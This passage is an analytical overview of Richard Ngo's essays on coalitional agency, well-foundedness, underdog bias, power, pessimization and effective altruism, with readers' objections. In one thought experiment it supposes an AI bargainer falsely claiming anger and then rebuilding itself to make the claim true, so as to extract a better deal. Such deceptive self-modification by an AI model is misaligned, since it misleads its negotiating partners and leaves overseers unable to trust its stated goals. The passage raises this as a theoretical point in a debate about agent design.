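One commenter thought the cake example got Alice's preferences wrong. If she values every slice equally, she should accept a 50% chance of slightly more than twice as much cake. She and Bob could therefore build an agent that gives all the cake to whichever of them is cheaper to supply. Ngo agreed, but replied that the bargain works only under ideal conditions. Each of them would exaggerate the cost of their own cake, and whoever learned they would get none would want to leave.

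Another commenter objected more generally that two AIs that merge should want a deal on the Pareto frontier, where neither can gain unless the other loses, and that every such deal produces an expected utility maximiser, perhaps after a coin toss to decide which one. Ngo answered with the example of a marriage. If both spouses make decisions, they will sometimes waste effort working against each other. It would be more efficient to make one of them a dictator who takes the other's wishes into account, but the other would have no way to enforce this. This is a good reply for agents that cannot verify each other's intentions.

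A third commenter described a scheme in which two AIs jointly supervise the construction of a replacement for one of them, so that both know what code it runs. Ngo thought this would help only if the code contained an explicit utility function, and a neural network that nobody can read doesn't contain one. Even then, an AI might claim that it gets very angry without cake, then rebuild itself to make the claim true and drive a harder bargain.

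The same commenter worried that expected utility maximisers would merge so easily that other agents, including humans, would feel pressure to become like them before understanding their own values. Ngo at first doubted that agents with explicit utility functions would be competitive enough for this to matter. But then he thought of companies, which merge fairly easily because they have something close to a single goal, shareholder value, and of Spain, which royal marriages helped unite because the monarchs' simple interests stood in for the country's messy ones. He concluded that he was looking for a way to get the benefits of simple, legible goals without the usual drawbacks.

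A critic who had heard Ngo speak at a conference on agent foundations doubted that a coalition of subagents would survive. The critic expected strong optimisation to turn the subagents into parts of a machine, like the organisms in a Portuguese man o' war, a colony whose specialised members cooperate so well that people mistake it for a single jellyfish. Subagents that bargain as equals might also pick a leader at random, and the coalition would then be an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

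Ngo replied that a random leader is very far from the Pareto frontier. That is wrong for his own cake example, where a coin toss gives each side half a cake on average, the same as an even split. His claim does hold when members value their first slice more than their last. If a share x is worth √x, for example, an even split is worth about 0.71 to each member and a coin toss only 0.5 on average. He admitted that coalitions can collapse, as countries often fall into dictatorship, but argued that countries that avoid dictatorship tend to overtake those that don't. Another reader doubted that this would last, since democracies have been dominant only since about the eighteenth century and automation could let dictatorships catch up.

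The critic also asked where the division into subagents stops, and pointed out that a basic chess engine is a useful agent without any. Ngo said it stops at subagents with very simple jobs, such as picking up a cup within the next second. Such a subagent could be an ordinary maximiser that scores 1 for success, 0 for failure and −10 for knocking the cup over. He needs coalitions for agents that form new concepts. If one part of such an agent comes up with a clever and convoluted plan, another part should be able to object that plans like this tend to fail, even if it cannot follow the details. Ngo accepts that an agent able to plan in the real world as precisely as the best engines plan in chess would no longer need this check, but he thinks that ability is well beyond superintelligence. The critic later became less confident in the standard theory but remained unconvinced by Ngo's.

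This is a fairly persuasive reason to take coalitions seriously, but it does not show that the same theory applies at every scale. One reader argued that evolution makes the individual organism special because its parts survive or die together, unlike the members of a community.

Ngo agrees that the mathematics is missing. He calls coalitional agency an interesting philosophical hypothesis that needs much more structure to become a meaningful theory, starting with an answer to what kind of coalition bargaining subagents would form. His central definition, of a coalition as an incentive-compatible procedure, is also in doubt. A commenter noted that any procedure can count as incentive-compatible if the members' strategies are built into it, and the definition would then convey very little.

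### Coherence and well-foundedness

Ngo's next essay, *Well-foundedness as an organizing principle of healthy minds and societies*, is less technical and discusses what makes a coalition work well. One answer is coherence, the extent to which the coalition acts as if it had consistent goals and beliefs. A coalition can be coherent because its members want to cooperate or because its leaders force them to, and Ngo thinks the first kind is much more robust.

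To capture the difference, he calls an agent well-founded to the extent that conflicts between its subagents do not cause conflicts inside those subagents. In a well-founded company, two executives can fight for power without their employees having to pick sides. In a well-founded marriage, neither spouse tries to win an argument by making the other feel ashamed. Ngo takes the name from set theory, where a well-founded set has a bottom element, though he admits the analogy is tenuous. He does not yet have a precise definition.

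Ngo invents two countries to show what the idea adds. In Holistan, the east and the west are enemies. They may cut ties or even fight a civil war, but each side is united. They can therefore also sign a peace treaty or become separate countries, and neighbours will still trust each other afterwards. In Fractistan, the enemies are two religious or ethnic groups who live side by side throughout the country. A full civil war is less likely there, but every town and neighbourhood has its own power struggle, and people still live among their former enemies after a national agreement. Both countries are incoherent, but only Holistan is fairly well-founded. Ngo's real examples of countries like Fractistan are Rwanda, Bosnia and India before partition.

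His real-world example of the first is weaker. He suggests that Europe recovered so well from the Second World War partly because the war was a fairly well-founded conflict between nation-states. But it also divided occupied countries between collaborators and resisters, and many people denounced their neighbours, so it fits Fractistan better than he allows.

North Korea is the opposite of Holistan, very coherent but poorly founded. The whole society follows the government, which follows one man. Ngo argues that this pushes dissent down into families, private thoughts and perhaps the subconscious, rather than getting rid of it. The state needs a huge apparatus to keep it there, and if that apparatus ever broke, the country would lose its coherence.

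A commenter on the essay thought that conflicts shouldn't always stay at the top. If a virus takes over some of the body's cells, the rest of the body should fight them, and if a manager is embezzling money, the staff should take sides. The virus is not quite a counterexample, because the heart can help fight an infection without being at war with itself. The embezzlement is a better one. If everybody in a department agrees that the manager is guilty, the department stays united, but if they disagree, the conflict has spread, and that may be better than staying out of it. The commenter suggested an exception for threats to the whole organisation, but expected people to fight over what counts as one.

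Ngo thinks suppressing conflict is sometimes useful. He expects repression to make outcomes worse on average but less variable, so it suits an agent that one big loss could destroy, such as a country at risk of invasion. Letting subagents express what they want tends to work out better but is riskier. For example, a couple who bicker about housework could talk about the fears behind it and end up either much closer or separated. He thinks people repress too much because their instincts have not adjusted to how safe and rich the world has become. He even suggests that for most countries, which face little risk of invasion, letting a region secede would often do more good than harm.

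The ideal coalition would avoid this trade-off. Ngo imagines "peace treaties" in which the main factions agree not to exploit conflicts lower down, much as liberalism lets people of different religions live together. But such a treaty gives the smaller groups nothing to unite around. Nationalism does, but it excludes outsiders. Borrowing terms from the writer R. R. Reno, Ngo calls a system like the treaty a "weak god" and one like nationalism a "strong god", and he considers how to balance them at many scales an unsolved problem.

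## The essays on politics and power

Ngo returned to writing about politics in 2025 with several essays on how people gain power, lose it and misjudge who has it. All of them are also on LessWrong, where readers disputed both the theories and the politics behind them.

### Underdog bias

In "Underdog bias rules everything around me" (August 2025), Ngo argues that people very often underrate their own side's power and overrate their enemies' power. He considers this the most important cognitive bias for understanding modern society.

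Ngo starts from the hostile media effect, a finding from psychology that people tend to see news coverage as slanted against their own side. When pro-Palestinian and pro-Israel students watched the same clip, each group tended to think it would win viewers over to the other side. Sports fans often feel the same way about referees. Ngo finds this striking because everyone sees the same footage, which leaves little room for bias, while most conflicts leave much more. To judge whether big corporations have too much power, for example, a person must decide whether to count them as one group, and how to weigh their money and lobbyists against the regulations and competitors that hold them back.

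Ngo thinks people usually make these choices in a way that makes their own side look weak. They run into their own side's limits every day, and its internal feuds seem impossible to fix. They can't see their opponents' plans, and they assume their opponents' feuds will soon end.

One of his six examples is government against industry. Regulators are short of money, struggle to hire talented people and face expensive lobbying. Companies compete fiercely with each other, and an official can burden them with red tape or block an acquisition. Another example is the two main American parties. Republicans see Democrats in charge of the universities, the civil service and much of the media, while Democrats see the Electoral College, the Senate and the Supreme Court as favouring Republicans.

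Ngo expects a bias this strong to have helped our ancestors somehow. Looking weak might attract sympathy, but real allies usually want to win, so he would expect people in a harsher world to exaggerate their strength. Fear might rouse a group's own members, as in fundraising emails that warn of imminent defeat, but it can also make them give up or change sides. His best guess, which he admits is very speculative, is that our ancestors could rarely change sides, so their only sensible response to being weaker was to fight harder.

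Some readers doubted that the bias exists. One pointed out that two sides can be equally scared of each other when only one is weaker, and thought this was true of ordinary voters and elites. Ngo had already said that the bias doesn't make anyone wrong to fear their opponents. Another reader noted that football fans with no local team nearly always pick one of the strongest. That is about whom outsiders support, so it mainly counts against the idea that looking weak attracts allies, which Ngo also doubted. A more damaging objection was that supporters of evenly matched teams or countries tend to expect their own side to win. Someone else suggested that people compare their position with total victory, in which case any ambitious group will feel weak without having misjudged its opponents.

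The hostile media effect is good evidence that people misjudge how fair a third party is, but whether they misjudge their enemies' strength is a different question. The six examples show that each side can plausibly describe itself as the weaker one, but Ngo never compares anybody's estimate of power with a measurement of it. A better test would ask both sides to forecast something with a clear result, such as a vote or a lawsuit, and check whether each predicts its own defeat too often. Still, the essay gives people good reason to consider that their opponents may be frightened too.

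### Coups and leaps of faith

Earlier in 2025, Ngo had written about the sources of power in *Power Lies Trembling*, a review of three books. It starts with Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, a study of military coups. Singh focused on Ghana, which had ten coup attempts between 1966 and 1983, and spent hundreds of hours interviewing people from both sides.

Singh thinks a coup is a coordination game, whereas some scholars treat it as a kind of election, which the more popular side wins, and others as a battle for key targets. Officers want above all to be on the winning side, so each tries to guess whom the others will support. A hated dictator can survive because everyone expects everyone else to obey. Plotters seize radio stations to announce that they have already won, and this can work even on listeners who don't believe it, if they think others will. Jerry Rawlings, a low-ranking Ghanaian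 soldier, took power with fewer than a dozen armed men, partly because the government had made itself look weak by broadcasting warnings about him. The Soviet plotters of 1991 had overwhelming force, but they let Boris Yeltsin reach the parliament and make speeches there, and eventually they lost their nerve.

In *How democracy ends*, Ngo asked what people knew about their country's commanders. If Singh is right, the commanders' own opinions matter less than what they expect each other to do.

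The second book, Timur Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies*, extends this to ordinary politics. Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misstating one's views to fit in. He cites a 1970s study in which 18% of white Americans favoured segregation but 47% believed that most white Americans did. Preference falsification can keep an unpopular opinion dominant for years, but the opinion can collapse suddenly once people learn how many others share their doubts.

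Ngo explains the collapse with a threshold model. Suppose a fraction x of people now do something, such as wearing a mask, and f(x) is the fraction who would do it after seeing that many others do so. The next fraction is then

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ).

In Ngo's example, if 35% of people wear masks, about 50% will want to, so the number rises. It stops changing where f(x) = x, meaning that the share of people who want to wear masks equals the share who already do. Such a point is stable if the curve crosses the diagonal from above to below, because small disturbances then die out. If the curve crosses from below to above, a small push starts a cascade.

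The sociologist Mark Granovetter's classic example, which is not in the review, shows how sensitive this can be to a small change in the crowd. A hundred people are in a square. The first will riot alone, the second will riot if one other person does, the third if two do, and so on, so all of them end up rioting. If the second person instead waits for two others, only the first person riots.

Ngo says the model is limited because it allows only two choices, has no memory and treats everyone's influence as equal. He also thinks it misleads people who try to estimate the curve before deciding what to do, because their own decision is part of the curve. Someone wondering whether to join a protest is reasoning much as thousands of others are. In such cases, Ngo therefore rejects causal decision theory, which counts only the effects of one's own act. He prefers theories that also treat the choice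 as evidence about what similar people will choose.

Ngo draws on Søren Kierkegaard's *Fear and Trembling*. A pragmatist joins a cause when the odds look good, but others can tell, and won't rely on him. Kierkegaard's "knight of resignation" keeps fighting because he has accepted defeat. His "knight of faith" faces the worst outcome and still believes that things will turn out well. Ngo thinks this faith is what inspires others to join. His examples include Gandhi, Churchill and Alexei Navalny's return to Russia. Navalny is an awkward choice, since the authorities arrested him when he landed and he died in prison three years later. A list of famous leaders also omits people whose faith inspired nobody else to join.

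Ngo says he has no simple way to decide when to have faith, though he thinks it should rest on values that many people share rather than on fear. Six months later he added a postscript doubting his emphasis on popular revolt. He wrote that crowds can behave like mobs, and that overthrowing a regime doesn't ensure the next will be better, as many Iranian revolutionaries learned.

### The consensus of power

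In his next essay, *Elite Coordination via the Consensus of Power*, Ngo applies the same reasoning to people who already hold power. His main example is "wokeness", by which he means the progressive politics that spread quickly through American institutions over the previous decade. He was struck that it had no obvious leader. Curtis Yarvin, a blogger hostile to democracy, had used the name "the cathedral" for the universities, newspapers and other institutions that behave like a single organisation. Yarvin attributed this behaviour to competition between ideas. Ngo thinks that may explain how an idea spreads, but not how its supporters coordinate.

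His answer is the consensus of power, the norms that are common knowledge among a ruling elite, weighted toward its more powerful members. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A person may not mind when somebody breaks one of these norms, but if others will punish her for associating with the offender, it is safer to join in the punishment. By joining in, she gives everyone else the same reason to punish, so a norm can last after most people have stopped supporting it.

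Ngo contrasts this kind of consensus with a conspiracy. Conspirators have leaders, so they can carry out complicated plans, but exposing those leaders may end the conspiracy. A consensus has no leaders to expose, but also nobody who can call a halt or try something new, so it changes course only after a conspicuous failure. He thinks this explains why leading Democrats stayed quiet about Joe Biden's age until his poor debate in 2024 and then turned on him almost at once. A conspiracy strong enough to remove Biden, he argues, would have chosen a more electable replacement than Kamala Harris. But conspirators might well have chosen Harris too, since she was already on the ticket and the election was only months away.

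Ngo recommends that opponents of a consensus either act where its defenders have no settled view, as Elon Musk did by buying Twitter, or provoke them into overreaching, as Gandhi did with his march against the salt tax. In the longer term, he wants a "liberalism 2.0". The original liberalism restrained rulers who relied on military force, and he thinks modern communications have made social pressure powerful enough to need similar limits.

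One reader objected to Ngo calling people who uphold a consensus "apparatchiks", because a Soviet official's power came from the party, while Western activists get theirs from people who associate freely. The objection matters because Ngo's argument depends on people upholding the consensus out of fear of each other. Newspaper editors may run similar stories for that reason, or because they went to similar universities and sincerely agree. Ngo gives little evidence to distinguish the two explanations.

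### How causes defeat themselves

"On Pessimization" (2025) discusses how a consensus that overreaches can damage its own cause. Pessimization is Ngo's name for achieving the opposite of one's goal. It can be direct, when an enemy tries to do whatever will hurt you most, as in revenge or torture, or indirect, when your own work helps others bring about what you feared. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards the Earth, and dangerous asteroids are so rare that misuse might be the bigger risk. Ngo says that early AI safety advocates made people aware of AGI but gave them little to do about it, so much of the new interest went into founding the companies that are now racing to build it.

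In perverse pessimization, a group sabotages the goal it officially pursues. Ngo suggests that some members fear success because their jobs and status depend on the problem persisting, and that others gain standing by showing they can flout the group's values. His examples include environmentalists who oppose nuclear power.

A reader replied in *Pessimization is Just Ordinary Failure* that ordinary mistakes explain most such cases and are more useful to study. The reader was especially puzzled to find liberalism among Ngo's examples, since it had dominated half the world for at least half a century. Ngo agreed that people could use the concept to demoralise activists. After the exchange, the reader saw more use for a narrower version of the concept, in which a small error can do activists far more harm than it would do elsewhere because they often have opponents.

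The narrower version is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on guesses about motives. Someone who thinks nuclear accidents are a serious danger can oppose nuclear power without secretly fearing a solution to climate change. Ngo's example about AI companies also fits the narrower version, since it requires only that the advocates failed to foresee what their listeners would do.

### A curriculum on Western decline

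In *21st Century Civilization curriculum*, Ngo (2025) announced a course he had drawn up with Samo Burja, who writes about how institutions rise and decay. Groups were to meet weekly to discuss the readings.

Ngo's *21st Century Civilization curriculum* is an eleven-week course on why Western countries have become worse at things they used to do well, such as building large infrastructure quickly, keeping crime low in cities and running competent bureaucracies. According to its introduction, modern elites often seem unserious by historical standards. The course begins with Western culture and civilisational decay, then covers the managerial state, the open society and its critics, and the psychology of elites. Later weeks include industry and money, "sociopolitics", and technology, and the last is about reviving virtue. Most of the readings are blog posts and informal essays, some of them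 about how to stay emotionally healthy while thinking about politics. Ngo does not offer a detailed plan for reversing the decline.

A commenter asked why Ngo had chosen these problems when ordinary people worry more about losing their jobs, homes or healthcare, and blamed exploitation by elites. Ngo replied that losing a job or a home isn't very frightening when labour and housing markets are healthy, and that overregulation had made them unhealthy. He added that the course does cover exploitation, but much of the money wasted on American healthcare doesn't even reach the elites. The commenter answered that the same fears appear throughout books set in India in the 1980s, Turkey in the 1920s and England in the early 1800s, where American-style overregulation can hardly be the cause. A market can also work smoothly and still favour employers or landlords. Ngo's point about waste is good,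 but it doesn't answer this objection.

Ngo did not expect the readings to persuade people who strongly disagreed with him, but he hoped they would at least see a coherent worldview.

### Why Ngo turned to politics

Ngo gave his reasons in the comments on *Elite Coordination via the Consensus of Power*. He believes LessWrong tried to seek the truth but shut out discussion of the culture war out of fear. Then, as he put it, "the culture war ate the world". He thinks harm followed because people had not thought clearly about it. His example is AI governance, which he says became a left-wing enterprise by default and tried to ally itself with AI ethics, a field more concerned with present harms such as bias. In a footnote to the essay, he criticises AI governance advocates for taking positions that would sound reasonable in Washington without preparing for a sudden change in what people there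 would take seriously. After ChatGPT appeared, outsiders such as Yudkowsky and the Future of Life Institute brought the risks into mainstream debate.

His other reason is intellectual. A reader with a background in English and digital humanities told him that scholars had "done to death" the idea of a ruling class with a shared culture. Ngo accepted that he was probably reinventing things, but he wanted concepts that explain current events, draw on game theory and fit his understanding of intelligence, so that he could connect his thinking about society with his thinking about AI. His contrast between conspiracies and consensuses makes this connection by treating conspiracies as centralised agents and consensuses as distributed ones, both large and made of people, which is close to his idea of coalitional agency.

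In the same discussion, Ngo said that talking about the culture war now carried very few political risks. One critic replied that he was confusing discussion of the culture war with agreement with Yarvin, and treating criticism of Yarvin as an attempt to silence that discussion. The critic thought people could adopt individual ideas from either side on their merits, but that dividing everyone into the woke and their enemies kept the conflict going. Another reader felt the risks had grown.

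When Resolution withdrew its job offer to Ngo in 2026, he wrote on LessWrong that it had done so after he sent its staff the curriculum, although one of them was more concerned about his tweets. In the discussion, readers quoted other posts from an anti-immigration account that he had once shared, and one reader called those posts outright bigotry against black people. Ngo declined to call them reprehensible. He argued that liberal norms had decayed in ways that made those norms useful to the illiberal left, but he also said that he didn't think the account was doing a "robustly good thing" and that he should have criticised Donald Trump's corruption more.

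Ngo reported that the reason for the withdrawal was that his opinions might put off other recruits, which is what his theory of the consensus of power predicts. But several people in the discussion disliked his views or the posts themselves, and the theory isn't needed to explain that.

### Effective altruism and AI safety in 2026

Ngo's known writing on these subjects from 2026 consists of short posts on LessWrong and comments on the EA Forum. On the EA Forum he described himself as someone who joined effective altruism long ago and has since disengaged. He had become sceptical of both its original spirit and its later focus on AI. He suggested that the AI company Anthropic was now the movement's unofficial centre, and worried that the rest of the movement might end up mainly supplying it with recruits.

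He also argued that cost-effectiveness, the movement's usual standard, is of little use in AI safety, because money can't buy the scarce talent, funders struggle to recognise good research even in hindsight, and much of the difficulty is in avoiding harm. People can calculate that AI safety does far more good per dollar than giving cash to the poor, but he thought a communist could make a similar calculation for a revolution, because the assumptions made beforehand determine the result.

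Another comment was about Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and major donor to effective altruism who went to prison for fraud. Ngo found it plausible that Bankman-Fried had sincerely shared most of the movement's stated principles but lacked the ordinary ethics it took for granted. If so, checking whether potential allies share those principles is a poor safeguard.

On LessWrong, Ngo criticised the AI safety community for planning around an intelligence explosion within a few years. He predicted that superintelligence would not arrive in the next eight years, but that change would be fast enough for people to feel that those who expected superintelligence had been right. One reader objected that the forecasters who had expected rapid progress had done better than the rest and deserved more trust. Ngo agreed that they had been closer than most, but thought everyone had failed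 to foresee how uneven AI's abilities would be. He thought this should make people less sure what they were forecasting.

Ngo thought some of the AI safety movement's actions had succeeded, though others had backfired. He compared the movement to an adolescent organism, whose lessons may matter more than its early results. One lesson he drew was to rely less on explicit models of the future. He argued that people can often trust an instinct such as honesty without knowing why it works, because evolution shaped such instincts to help groups cooperate. But by his account, underdog bias also evolved to help people in groups, and he tells people to resist it. He would therefore need a way to tell which instincts still work in the modern world.
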